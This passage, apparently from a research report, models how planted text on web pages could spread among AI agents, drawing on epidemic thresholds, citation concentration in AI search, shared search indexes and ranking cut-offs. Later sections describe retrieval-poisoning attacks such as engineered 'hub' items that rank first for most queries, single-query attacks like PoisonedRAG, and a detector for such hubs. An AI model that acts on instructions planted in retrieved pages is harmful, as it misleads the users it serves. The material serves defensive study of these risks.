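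They simulated infections on networks of up to 8.5 million members, in which the number of links per member followed a power law with an exponent of 3. Members could recover and catch the virus again. The threshold disappeared. In such networks, the threshold equals ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, where k is now a member's number of links. For exponents above 2 and up to 3, this ratio falls towards zero as the network grows, because ⟨k²⟩ increases without limit while ⟨k⟩ does not.

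Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues showed that the threshold in a two-sided network can vanish only if ⟨k²⟩ or ⟨m²⟩ grows without limit, and that one of them is enough. Capping how many pages each agent reads would keep ⟨m²⟩ small, but the heavy tail in pages' audiences would still push the threshold down. But the two-sided structure slows this fall. Using surveys of people's lifetime numbers of sexual partners, the researchers calculated that the threshold for a population of a million was 53% higher for Sweden and 130% higher for Britain than in a model that ignored the division into men and women. A model that lumped agents and pages together could overstate the danger in the same way.

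An outbreak can be small even when the threshold vanishes. In the network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, the infected share is roughly 2 × e^(−1/(3λ)) when the spreading rate λ is low. At a rate of 0.05, the infection persists in about 0.25% of members, and at half that rate, in about 0.0003%. Real networks are finite, so they always have some threshold, though *Epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks* describes it as extremely small in large ones.

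Later work changed the explanation for networks whose links stay fixed. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) showed in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* that a single hub with k_max neighbours can keep an infection going if the spreading rate exceeds 1/√k_max. The hub infects its neighbours, recovers, and then catches the infection from them again. The threshold therefore approaches zero as a network grows, provided its biggest hub keeps growing too, even if ⟨k²⟩ stays finite. A hub can't sustain an infection this way if recovery brings immunity, because it can catch the infection only once.

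A similar loop could form around a web page that the same agents check every day. If a million agents read and write to it, the loop can sustain itself once (a/u) × (b/v) exceeds one millionth. Editors might repeatedly remove the bad text, and agents that had read it might put it back. The original formula better describes agents that choose new pages for every task, since Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found that it works when contacts keep changing. It also gives the threshold for fixed networks with exponents between 2 and 2.5, a range that includes many estimates for links on the web.

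*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) projects how self-spreading attacks might move between agents, but it assumes that every agent has the same average number of contacts, which leaves out any effect of hubs.

### What brings the threshold back?

The formula assumes that, apart from the constants a and b, an agent is as likely to write to a page as to read it. Most popular pages don't work like this. For example, millions of agents may read a newspaper's front page, but only the newspaper's staff can change it.

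Tanimoto (2011), in *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks*, studied networks in which infection travels along each link in only one direction. The threshold then depends on whether members with many incoming links also have many outgoing links. If the two numbers are unrelated, the threshold is 1/⟨k⟩, the same as in a network where everyone has equally many links. For web pages, the corresponding numbers are how many agents can write to a page and how many read it. If these are unrelated, a contaminated agent's text reaches pages with an average audience of 20 in the Zipf example, rather than 159,000, and the threshold returns to one in 400.

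Such a relation can be weak, as it is for hyperlinks. In the four crawls that Serrano and colleagues analysed, pages with more incoming links tended to have more outgoing links, but only up to a few hundred or a thousand incoming links. Beyond that, there was no noticeable relation. For the 2001 crawl, Tanimoto's formula gives a threshold of about 0.04. If every page had as many outgoing links as incoming ones, the threshold would be about 0.0002. Links differ from reading and writing, however, and a forum where every reader can post may come much closer to the dangerous second case.

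Popular pages may also let outsiders write but make it harder, for example by reviewing edits or requiring an established account. *Degree dependent transmission rates in epidemic processes* (Baxter and Timár, 2021) calculates what happens if the transmission rate changes with the number of contacts. Suppose that in the two-sided model, the rate of writing bad text to a page falls in proportion to 1/k^s, where s measures how quickly protection increases with audience. The term ⟨k²⟩ then becomes ⟨k^(2 − s)⟩. With s = 1, it is just ⟨k⟩, and the heavy tail no longer matters. A page with ten times the audience is then ten times harder to contaminate on each visit, so every page receives bad text equally often.

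Faster cleaning has the same effect on the formula. In *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, Dezső and Barabási let the cure rate rise in proportion to k^s and found that any s above zero restored a threshold in their network, which had an exponent of 3. If page audiences followed a power law with an exponent of 2.1, the same calculation would require s to be above 0.9, so a page with ten times the audience would need cleaning about eight times as fast. Cleaning popular pages only slightly faster would raise the threshold, but the threshold would still fall towards zero as the web grew.

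The two kinds of protection add up. A page with 100 times the audience could be ten times harder to write to and get cleaned ten times faster, which gives a total s of 1. For the Zipf example, measuring protection relative to a page with an average audience, the thresholds are as follows:

| Protection of a page with 100 times the audience | Total s | Threshold for (a/u) × (b/v) |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for other pages | 0 | 1 in 3.2 million |
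| 10 times stronger | 0.5 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 100 times stronger | 1 | 1 in 400 |

Even the middle case raises the threshold by a factor of about 166. Protection too weak to cancel the effect of popularity can therefore still stop contamination that would otherwise spread. This increase is also a reason to protect hubs first.

Pages could be cleaned at a rate proportional to their audience without any deliberate policy. If someone notices and removes bad text after about 100 reads on any page, a popular page gets cleaned sooner because it reaches 100 reads sooner. Each bad page then produces about 100 contaminated reads, however popular it is. Yang, Ren and colleagues studied a comparable case in *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity*, where every infected member makes the same number of contacts, A, in each time step. The epidemic threshold was 1/A in all the networks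 they simulated, including those with large hubs.

The weak point is the assumption that more reads lead to faster discovery. This is plausible for a false claim in an encyclopedia article, which people who know the subject may correct, but much less so for instructions that human visitors can't see or for pages visited mostly by agents. A thousand more visits by agents that neither recognise nor report the bad text would add exposures without speeding up the cleanup.

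## Do AI search tools and browsing agents rely on the same few sites?

Measuring how much AI systems rely on the same few sites would take records of the pages they open, but the companies that hold those records rarely publish them. Researchers instead count the citations that AI search services show their users. Citations are an imperfect substitute because the services also read pages they don't cite.

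If a service takes many of its citations from one site, contamination on that site can reach many of the service's users. It can reach agents from other makers only if they use the site too. Each of ten services could take half of its citations from 20 sites that none of the others use.

### Concentration within one service

The audit by Liu and colleagues covers the most services. In March 2026 they asked each of ten services 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations of 6,356 domains. The questions were about products, technical documentation, news and matters of opinion, roughly half of them in Chinese and half in English. On Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, the 20 most-cited domains received 70.8% of the citations. On DeepSeek the top 20 received 20.5%, and the other eight services fell in between.

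The leading domain's share of citations is more useful for estimating how far contamination could reach. Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, received 20% of Wenxin's citations, while Wikipedia received only 3.2% of ChatGPT's and YouTube 3.7% of Perplexity's. The Herfindahl index (the sum of squared shares) can't exceed the largest share, so it was at most about 0.03 for ChatGPT. For Wenxin, it was at least 0.04 because of Baijiahao alone. If bad text landed on a domain with a probability equal to its share of ChatGPT's citations, and covered every page there, it would reach on average no more than about 3% of those citations.

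Some of the concentration arises because companies' chatbots cite the companies' own sites. Baidu's domains made up 24.4% of the citations of its chatbot Wenxin, 13.7 times their share on the other services. ByteDance's domains made up 25.9% of the citations of its chatbot Doubao, and Tencent's made up 14.2% of those of its chatbot Yuanbao.

Baidu's AI search summaries also draw heavily on a few sites. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 real English search queries into Chinese and recorded the sources displayed in the AI summaries on Baidu's and Google's results pages. Baidu's summaries cited 443 hosts, and the most-cited host received 27.1% of the references. Google's summaries for the Chinese queries cited 2,843 hosts, and the most-cited host received 6.6%. The hosts Baidu cited most included its own encyclopedia,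 its question-and-answer site and Baijiahao. Li and colleagues counted these separately, and counting them together as baidu.com would make the citations even more concentrated. The searches came from Milan, so users in China may see different sources.

Answers about companies draw on a much longer list of sites. In the main part of the data in Żatuchin (2026), *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, which covers Nordic and Baltic markets, 3,863 of 21,033 domains (about 18%) supplied 80% of 131,514 citations. The citations were very uneven, but still spread across thousands of sites. The remaining 17,170 domains received about 1.5 citations each. Wikipedia was the most cited site in 11 of 12 query languages. In the Polish data, though, four recruitment sites together received 637 citations, compared with 297 for Polish Wikipedia, so a site can be a hub for a particular kind of question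 without being one for the web as a whole.

### News sources

News citations can be even more concentrated. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed about 24,000 conversations from a website where people ask two AI search models their own questions and pick the better answer. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and 9% of their 366,000 citations led to news outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, the Associated Press received 12.2%, and the top 20 outlets together received 67.3%. The top 20's share was 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's.

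Nielsen's *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated* compares the concentration of news sources in AI tools with that in older ways of getting news. Its AI figures come from Roa Powell and Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, who put 100 invented British news queries to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Nielsen calculated a Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, for each tool from the shares of the ten most-cited brands. All four values were far higher than the 2017 values for British online news that people reached directly, through search or through social media. They were also higher than those for television and printed newspapers.

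The 2017 and AI figures measure different things. Most of the 2017 data record what people opened over time, while the AI data record what four tools cited in reply to a list of test questions. A different list might give different shares. Nielsen says the comparison is not like-for-like, and also mentions French research by Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch that found concentration values of about 2,000, the usual threshold for a highly concentrated market. Competition economists square percentages, so their 2,000 equals 0.2 on the scale used here.

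Relying heavily on large news agencies also differs from relying heavily on a site where anyone can post. A false Reuters report would reach a large share of OpenAI's news answers, but an outsider would first have to get it past Reuters' editors.

### Is AI search narrower than ordinary search?

Other studies find that AI search uses a wider range of sites than ordinary search. In the largest, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025), Zhang, Ye and colleagues sent 55,936 queries to six AI services and to Google and Bing. Of all the domains returned, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% appeared in both AI answers and ordinary search results. All six AI services also spread their citations more evenly across domains than Google or Bing did, at least by the Gini coefficient.

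Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran 4,706 queries on Google's ordinary search and five AI systems. On average, 53% of the domains in Google's AI Overviews were not in the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were not in the top 100. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) also found little overlap between AI systems' sources and Google's top ten for 1,000 consumer queries, such as requests for the most reliable smartphones. GPT-4o had the least overlap.

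All of this is consistent with the concentration that Liu and colleagues found. Ordinary search results are concentrated too, so an AI service can take a large part of its citations from a few sites and still use a wider range than Google. A service can also rely on a different set of sites from Google's and be just as concentrated, even though the two overlap little.

The Gini coefficient makes comparisons harder because it depends on the size of the sample. It is the average absolute difference between the citation counts of two randomly chosen domains, divided by twice the mean count. It is 0 if every cited domain has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one domain has nearly all of them. It depends on sample size because it leaves out domains that never appear in the sample.

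Suppose a service's citations follow a Zipf law over a million domains, as in the earlier examples. An audit of 1,000 citations would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.29. With 10,000 citations it would be about 0.45, and with 100,000 about 0.60, even though the service behaved the same way each time. In a small sample, most cited domains have only one citation, so they look equal. As the sample grows, the popular domains gain many more citations than the others, which raises the coefficient. The top 20 domains' share of citations, by contrast, would stay near 25%.

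This probably explains much of the difference that Zhang and colleagues found. When they tested the difference by resampling the queries many times, Gemini and Grok differed clearly from both search engines, and ChatGPT differed only from Google. These three services have the fewest citations in the data, from about 62,000 for Grok to 207,000 for ChatGPT. The test found no significant difference for Perplexity, Google's AI Mode and Copilot, which have more citations. Zhang and colleagues suspect that low citation counts contributed to the differences for Gemini and Grok. Resampling doesn't correct for this, because each new sample contains about as few citations as the original.

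The choice of questions also affects how concentrated citations appear. For *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) asked four services the same 32 questions about phone contracts, property, sports goods and electronics almost every day for about eight weeks. The mean Gini coefficient was 0.715, among the higher values in these audits. With so few questions, sites that answer one of them well are cited day after day. This raises the coefficient but doesn't show that the services rely on those sites for other questions.

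The Gini coefficient can also rank services differently from the share of citations that go to the leading sites. In *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), Perplexity gave its top 25 domains the largest share of citations among four services, 31.6%, but its Gini coefficient (0.56) was lower than ChatGPT's (0.65) and Gemini's (0.60). In Yang's news data, by contrast, Perplexity's models had the smallest top-20 share but a higher coefficient than Google's, which Yang attributes to the many outlets that Perplexity cited only once or twice.

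| Audit | What it covers | Share of leading sources | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Ten services, mixed questions | Top 20: 20.5–70.8% | not given |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Four services | Top 25: 15.6–31.6% | 0.49–0.65 |
| Schulte and colleagues | Four services, 32 commercial questions | not given | 0.67–0.78 |
| Yang | Three makers, news only | Top 20: 28.5–67.3% | 0.69–0.83 |
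| Li and colleagues, Baidu | Search summaries, by host | Top 1: 27.1% | 0.90 |
| Li and colleagues, Google | Search summaries, by host | Top 1: 5.5–6.6% | 0.46–0.50 |

The gap between Baidu and Google is more trustworthy than most comparisons in the table because Li and colleagues counted both the same way and collected samples of similar size. They collected 6,154 references from Baidu and between 8,000 and 9,100 from Google in each language.

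The number of citations a service gives can vary widely between audits. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 data, 82% of Grok's answers cited no website. In Liu and colleagues' March 2026 audit, Grok averaged 52 citations per question, more than any other service. Zhang and colleagues used many short trending keywords, while Liu and colleagues used detailed questions, but Grok may also have changed. A service that gives 52 citations per question has to go far beyond the best-known sites, so its top 20 sites will tend to make up a smaller share of its citations.

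### Are the cited sites less popular?

AI services generally cite somewhat less popular sites than Google does, though not all of them do. Two studies measured popularity with the Tranco list, which ranks the million most popular domains. Kirsten and colleagues found that 89% of the sites in Google's ordinary results were on the list, compared with 81% to 86% for the AI systems. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median rank was 746 for Google, 713 for ChatGPT and 3,912 for Copilot.

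Even for Copilot, half of the cited domains with a rank were among the 4,000 or so most popular on the web. But only about half of all cited domains had a rank, so the typical cited site is much less popular than the medians imply.

AI citations are more spread out across sites than people's browsing, so figures for human traffic overstate how much AI search depends on the most popular sites. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries on Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini in December 2025. The 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of the sources in ordinary results, about 36.5% in AI Overviews and 27.9% in Gemini. In the Chrome browsing data described earlier, the top 100 sites alone took almost 40% of page loads.

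The difference from ordinary search is largest for the source listed first. The top 1,000 sites supplied 52.7% of first-listed sources in Google Search, 40% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. So an attacker who can't get onto a famous site may have a better chance of a top place in an AI answer than in ordinary results.

### Do different services cite the same sites?

Most studies measure the overlap between two lists of sites with the Jaccard index, which is the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 sites each with ten in common contain 30 different sites, so their index is 10/30, or 0.33.

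Two of the ten services that Liu and colleagues compared typically shared about seven of their top 20 domains (a mean index of 0.20) and about 14 of their top 50 (0.16). Some pairs agreed much more. Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten domains, and Reddit came first on both. DeepSeek and Qwen shared six of their top ten. Pairs that combined a Chinese-web service with an English-web service agreed less on average.

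SMZDM, a Chinese shopping-advice site, appeared on more services than any other site, though it isn't one of the world's most visited. All ten services cited it, for a total of 268 citations. Reddit received 572, but from only four services. These totals depend heavily on Grok, which produced more than a third of all the citations in the study.

Li and colleagues found much lower overlap, with an index of 0.03 between the Chinese summaries of Baidu and Google. But they compared every host, including the thousands that appeared only once or twice. Two samples from the same service would also differ in many of these rare hosts, so the figure makes the services look more different than they are. The index also gives an encyclopedia with hundreds of citations the same weight as a blog with one.

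The reach of bad text across services depends on how much each service uses the shared sites. One can measure this by multiplying each site's share of citations on one service by its share on another, then adding up the products. The sum is the probability that two random citations, one from each service, lead to the same site. If bad text lands on a site with probability equal to that site's share of citations on one service, the sum is also the text's expected reach on the other.

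By a rough estimate from Yang's lists of the top 20 news outlets, two random news citations by OpenAI's models lead to the same outlet about 8% of the time, mostly because of Reuters. The chance is only roughly 0.5% to 1% if one citation comes from OpenAI's models and the other from Perplexity's, which cite Reuters in just 1.5% of their news citations. Four outlets (the Associated Press, Forbes, TechRadar and India Times) are in the top 20 for all three companies.

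The news outlets cited by models from the same maker overlapped far more. Yang compared how often each model cited each outlet using cosine similarity, which is 0 if two models have no outlet in common and 1 if they cite all outlets in the same proportions. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 for models from the same maker and from 0.11 to 0.58 for models from different makers. A contaminated news site is therefore much more likely to reach agents across one company's products than across the industry.

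Wikipedia is the most likely exception. It ranked first in nearly all of Żatuchin's query languages and was ChatGPT's most-cited source in Liu and colleagues' data. Zhang and colleagues looked at the cited domains rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news and information sites. Wikipedia made up 32% of these domains' appearances overall and 41% in Gemini's answers. But most cited domains are unrated, so Wikipedia's share of all citations is far smaller.

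Agreement may also be higher on harmful sites. Zhang and colleagues checked about 125,000 domains with VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of 97 security vendors, and found 439 that at least two vendors considered malicious. They then compared different tools' answers to the same query when both answers contained a malicious domain. For 85% of the pairs of search tools, the average Jaccard index of the malicious domains was above 0.5. Few answers contained a malicious domain, so this doesn't show that the tools often lead people to the same malicious site. Most of the answers that did contain one contained only one, so two such answers usually agreed fully or not at all.

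### From sites to pages

Contamination usually sits on one page, but figures for the share of citations that go to the most-cited individual pages are hard to find. The available figures suggest that these shares are small. Zhang and colleagues' queries, including those to Google and Bing, returned about 1.4 million different links on 124,287 domains. The average was about 11 pages per domain, and large sites must have had far more.

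Grossman and colleagues measured page-level overlap between three Google products. For the same query, the mean Jaccard index was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary search, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary search, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Each product returned about nine sources, so AI Overviews and Gemini typically had two pages in common. The three products mostly return different pages even though both AI products build on Google's search, so services from different companies are unlikely to overlap much more.

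Publishers' decisions account for part of the difference. Websites can block a Google crawler setting called Google-Extended, which keeps their pages out of Gemini's answers but not out of AI Overviews. Ordinary search and AI Overviews both regularly used 21 large publishers that block it, including Reuters, the BBC and CNN, but Gemini never cited them. A contaminated page on one of these sites could reach users through AI Overviews but not through Gemini's citations.

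Even within one service, the sources vary from answer to answer. When Schulte and colleagues repeated a question within 24 hours, the sources of two answers had a mean Jaccard index between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the topic. Answers from consecutive days agreed about as much, so most of the variation comes from chance within the service, not changes on the web. ChatGPT was the least consistent, at 0.23, and Gemini the most, at 0.51. Over longer periods, the web and the services also change. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found an index of 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.45 for ordinary search.

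If two equally long answers have an index of 0.33, they share half of their sources, so a source cited in one person's answer has about an even chance of appearing when the next person asks the same question. This variation limits how many people a contaminated page reaches if each person asks once, but it also gives more pages a chance to reach someone. An agent that repeats a search several times is more likely to come across a given bad page.

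Answers that draw on the same sources do not always match either. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses to 200 questions that call for a list, such as a request for good board games. When the same service answered the same question twice, the first item differed 32% of the time. They also scored how well the lists agreed, from 0 to 1, with more weight on the top places. Two ChatGPT answers that used the same search query and cited the same sites scored 0.82 on average, so even these often differed. Switching to another service lowered agreement by 0.18 compared with rerunning the same one. If a page contains a planted claim, some answers that draw on it may therefore repeat the claim prominently, while others put it lower down or leave it out.

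### Where do browsing agents go?

Browsing agents may visit quite different sites from the ones that AI search tools cite. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the agent traffic the company saw in June 2026 went to three sectors: online shops (43.8%), media (41.3%) and travel (13.5%). Financial services received less than half a percent.

The data come only from sites that use HUMAN's product, so the shares may partly reflect which kinds of company buy it. They also don't measure how concentrated the visits are within a sector, since the 43.8% could have gone to a handful of large shops or to thousands of small ones.

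However, three agents produced most of the traffic: Perplexity's AI browser Comet (47.6%), Anthropic's Claude (20.8%) and OpenAI's browser Atlas (16.5%). On a page with this mix of visitors, a text that misled only Comet's agent could affect almost half of the agent visits, and one that misled all three could affect about 85%.

Perplexity's own data show a different pattern of agent use. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025) analysed hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet and its built-in assistant. The largest categories were productivity and learning, according to Stein's summary in *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Media and entertainment made up 16% of the assistant's use and shopping 10%, according to the market research company EMARKETER.

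Shops and media make up 85% of HUMAN's data but about a quarter of Perplexity's. This gap is hard to attribute to different agents, since Perplexity's browser, Comet, produces nearly half of HUMAN's agent traffic. Part of the explanation may be the mix of sites that use HUMAN's product. The datasets also measure different things, because Perplexity's classifies what users asked for, whereas HUMAN's counts traffic to websites. A single request to find a cheap flight may open dozens of pages, while a request to tidy up a document may open none outside the user's own account. Public pages therefore probably pose a greater risk in shopping and travel than the share of requests in those categories suggests.

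Many agents also do most of their work away from such sites. Stein examined 177,436 agent tools that developers had published by February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software and data. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. These figures don't show whether anyone used a downloaded tool, or which pages an agent opened with it. But a programming agent has more reason to consult code repositories and technical documentation than newspapers or travel sites, so its hubs may be sites that get little attention from the general public. Stein also found rapid growth in general-purpose tools, including ones that let an agent operate a browser and open any web page.

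## How do shared search indexes and rankings concentrate what agents read?

Agents usually find web pages through a search service, and many assistants share the same few services. If a contaminated page ranks high in an index that several companies use, it can reach all of their agents. Ranking further narrows the range of pages agents read, because they read only some of the results.

### Which indexes serve the main assistants?

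Google's Gemini and AI Overviews use Google's own index. Microsoft's Copilot relies on Bing's, and Microsoft also supplies competitors. *Grounding at scale*, Microsoft's June 2026 announcement of a retrieval service called Web IQ, says the company's systems already power "most of the world's major AI assistants", but it names only Copilot and ChatGPT and gives no query volumes.

OpenAI discloses little about who supplies ChatGPT's search results. *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "sometimes partners with other search providers", while OpenAI tells business and education customers that their queries may go to Bing. Rudzki, in *ChatGPT built its own search index*, found more detail in the data that ChatGPT's servers send to users' browsers. For two months in mid-2026, results in this data were labelled with one of four sources: OpenAI's own index and three services that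 copy results from other search engines. Rudzki, whose employer sells tools for monitoring AI search, counts at least eight outside suppliers in all.

According to Rudzki, two of the eight suppliers copy Google's results and a third passes on listings from Google Maps, so the eight are not independent indexes. A page that ranks high on Google can therefore enter ChatGPT by several routes. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Is Using Google Search To Answer Your Questions* describes a test in which Abhishek Iyer, a former Google engineer, created dummy pages that appeared only in Google's index. ChatGPT later used those pages to answer questions. The test shows that a page can reach ChatGPT through Google's index alone, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT uses that index.

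OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, testified in 2025 that the company aimed to serve about 80% of its traffic from its own search index and was "nowhere near close". In August 2026, Rudzki saw a shopping experiment running in 8% of chats. It was apparently designed to favor OpenAI's index over outside results.

Brave runs another widely shared search index. In March 2025, Willison asked Anthropic's Claude to search for facts about pelicans, and the ten results Claude cited exactly matched Brave's results for the same search (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic Trust Center*). Anthropic still listed Brave as a web search supplier in July 2026, according to a copy of the list stored by ConductAtlas (2026). The list also included TurboPuffer, a search database that Anthropic had added in May, but its role in Claude's search is not public (Xponent21, *What is turbopuffer?*).

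Brave also sells access to its index to Meta, Perplexity, Mistral and Cohere, according to Huang's *The Startup Powering Perplexity, Meta's AI Search*. In November 2026 the *New York Times* sued Brave for allegedly supplying its articles to Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere, according to Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026). The AI companies are not defendants. If the report and the allegation are both right, one page near the top of Brave's results could reach the users of six competing companies. But some of these companies also use other suppliers. Perplexity, for example, used copied Google results in 2025, according to a report by The Information quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025).

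### What changed when Microsoft closed its search interface?

Smaller developers used to buy Bing's results through the Bing Search APIs, which let a program send a query and get back a list of results. Microsoft retired the APIs on 11 August 2025 and pointed customers to Grounding with Bing Search, part of its Azure service for building agents. Customers had 90 days to move, and the replacement costs 40% to 483% more, according to PPC Land. Larger customers such as DuckDuckGo reportedly kept their access (Thurrott, *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs*).

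The replacement also gives developers less control. With the old interface, a developer's program could merge Bing's results with others, re-sort them or drop a suspicious one before a model read anything. Neowin reported that the new service does not give developers the raw content. Microsoft therefore has more control over what a model reads. Its filters may be better than a small developer's, but its mistakes affect every customer at once.

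No public figures show where the developers went. Some use intermediaries such as Tavily, which sells search to makers of agents but does not own the underlying index, according to Sacra's *Bing API Deprecation Impacts Tavily*. Others copy results from search engines without paying for them, a method that can fail without warning. *Web search* (inference-bot, 2026), a support ticket from a small chat provider, reports that citations stopped working after Brave changed its results pages in November 2026 to deter copying. There are more search products than indexes, so agents from unrelated developers may share an index without their users knowing.

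The most important missing numbers are the shares of agents' queries that each index answers, which only the companies could provide. Suppose three indexes answered 50%, 30% and 20% of queries. A page that ranked high only in the largest could reach at most half of the agents asking about its subject. Two random queries would have a 38% chance (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) of going to the same index.

Even agents that share an index may read different pages, as the small overlap between the sources of Google's AI Overviews and Gemini showed.

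### The ranking cut-off

If an agent opens only the first few search results, the pages ranked below them get no exposure. Suppose 1,000 people ask their agents about the same dishwasher fault. The agents search with five wordings, each used by 200 agents, and 100 pages match. The table shows four of these pages.

| Page | Rank for each of the five wordings | Readers if agents open three results | Readers if agents open ten |
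|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 2, 5, 1, 6, 2 | 600 | 1,000 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 1,000 |
| D | 40, 2, 50, 60, 35 | 200 | 200 |

Page C ranks fourth for every wording, so no agent reads it if agents open only the top three results. Page D ranks far down for four of the wordings but in the top three for the fifth, which brings it 200 readers. An attacker who cannot outrank the leading pages for the usual wording may therefore reach more agents by targeting an unusual one.

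A shared ranking also makes agents succeed or fail together. If all 1,000 agents searched with the same wording, they would read the same three pages. If one of the 100 pages, picked at random, were bad, there would be a 3% chance that all of the agents read it and a 97% chance that none did. If each agent instead opened three of the pages at random, about 30 agents would read the bad one. The average is 30 in both cases, but the shared ranking makes it far more likely that every agent is exposed at once.

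Agents' searches may be alike partly because assistants rewrite users' questions, turning many different wordings into the same few searches. But OpenAI says that ChatGPT may also add the user's approximate location or details from saved memories. Two people in different cities who ask for nearby restaurants would then get different results, though they might get the same ones if they asked about a dishwasher.

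Willison's test of Claude and a ChatGPT shopping experiment suggest that assistants often stop at about ten results. In the shopping experiment, Rudzki interpreted the server data as showing that a keyword search narrowed the field to ten sources for ranking. Neither test measures how quickly a page's chance of being read falls with its position. Measuring that would require giving a model the same results in different orders and recording what it opened.

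The cut-off may apply to a different ranking from the one people see, since Google's AI Overviews often cite sites that are missing from the top ordinary results. The service may send other queries or re-sort the candidates, so a page's position in ordinary results is a poor guide to how likely agents are to read it. Cut-offs also seem to differ between services, since the number of citations they give varies widely.

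According to Microsoft, Web IQ can also filter text within each page, giving a model selected passages instead of whole documents to reduce the amount of text the model processes. Bad text in a comment at the bottom of a long page may therefore never reach the model, even if the page ranks first. But the model can also receive a false claim without the correction printed below it.

### Why some items rank high for unrelated queries

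Older search engines mainly matched words, but many newer ones compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Microsoft describes large-scale search as moving towards using embeddings for the first step and finer matching afterwards. This matters for contamination because embedding search can favour an item that few people have linked to or visited.

An embedding model gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow of length 1 in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, often several hundred or more. The similarity between a query q and an item x is the sum of the products of their numbers:

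q·x = Σ q_i x_i

The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The search returns the items with the highest similarity.

In such spaces, some items turn up among the nearest neighbours of very many queries. Researchers call this hubness. One way to see why it happens is to split each query into c, the average of all queries, and r, the part that is particular to that query:

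q·x = c·x + r·x

The first term, which measures how close an item is to the average query, is the same for every query. The second depends on what the query is about, but if the query-specific parts point in all directions equally, it typically varies by only about 1/√d in d dimensions. That is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.03 in 1,024. A 0.1 lead over rival items in the first term is therefore small compared with the typical variation in three dimensions, but about three times that variation in 1,024. Real queries do not spread out evenly, and relevant items still stand out, but an item close to the average query starts with an advantage on every query.

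A natural hub can be harmless, such as a general photograph that loosely fits many captions, but it can also be irrelevant to most of the queries that retrieve it.

### One engineered item for 21,000 queries

In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (December 2024), Zhang, Suya and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a hub on purpose. Their main test used a collection of 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, with each caption serving as a search query. They made small changes to an ordinary image, using 100 of the captions as sample queries, and then added the altered image to the collection.

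The altered image ranked first for more than 21,000 of the 25,000 captions, or 84%. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102, and an average image would rank first for five. The natural hub therefore ranked first about 20 times as often as an average image, and the altered image more than 4,000 times as often.

The engineered image needed only a place in the collection, with no links, visitors or history. In the calculations of reach from page traffic, an attacker gained by adding text to an already popular page, whereas here the item itself becomes the hub when it enters the index.

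In this test, however, the attacker knew the embedding model and had sample queries from the real set, and the collection was tiny compared with the web. Zhang and colleagues also studied weaker attackers, including ones without access to the target model, but the 84% does not predict the result for a search engine that keeps its model secret and combines embeddings with other signals.

Text is harder to engineer than images because a changed word is visible, while small changes to a photograph's pixels can go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on text collections needed passages of meaningless text, which a person or a filter may spot.

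PoisonedRAG and GASLITE, two attacks on text retrieval presented at security conferences in 2025, are narrower. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) class both as aimed at single queries. A document planted this way reaches only the agents that ask the chosen question, though there may be many of them if the question is common. Pathak and Sharma tested broader hubs on 100,000 documents about finance, medicine and science. They calculated ideal embeddings, then looked for real text whose embeddings came close. The texts had an average similarity of 0.86 to the ideal, but they did not read as normal language. Engineered hubs are therefore possible in text, but so far they are less convincing to a human reader than the images.

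### Scanning an index for hubs

A hub has to appear in many searches to be useful, and this makes it conspicuous. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, used this in a scanner that they released as open-source software. It works in three main steps:

1. It runs a large set of sample queries against the index and counts how often each item appears near the top, with more weight for higher positions.
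2. It compares each count with the median for all items. The median is a better baseline than the mean because a few extreme hubs would pull the mean upwards.
3. It groups the queries by subject and checks how widely each item's appearances spread. A normal document about mortgages appears mostly for queries about money, whereas a broad hub also appears for recipes and football.

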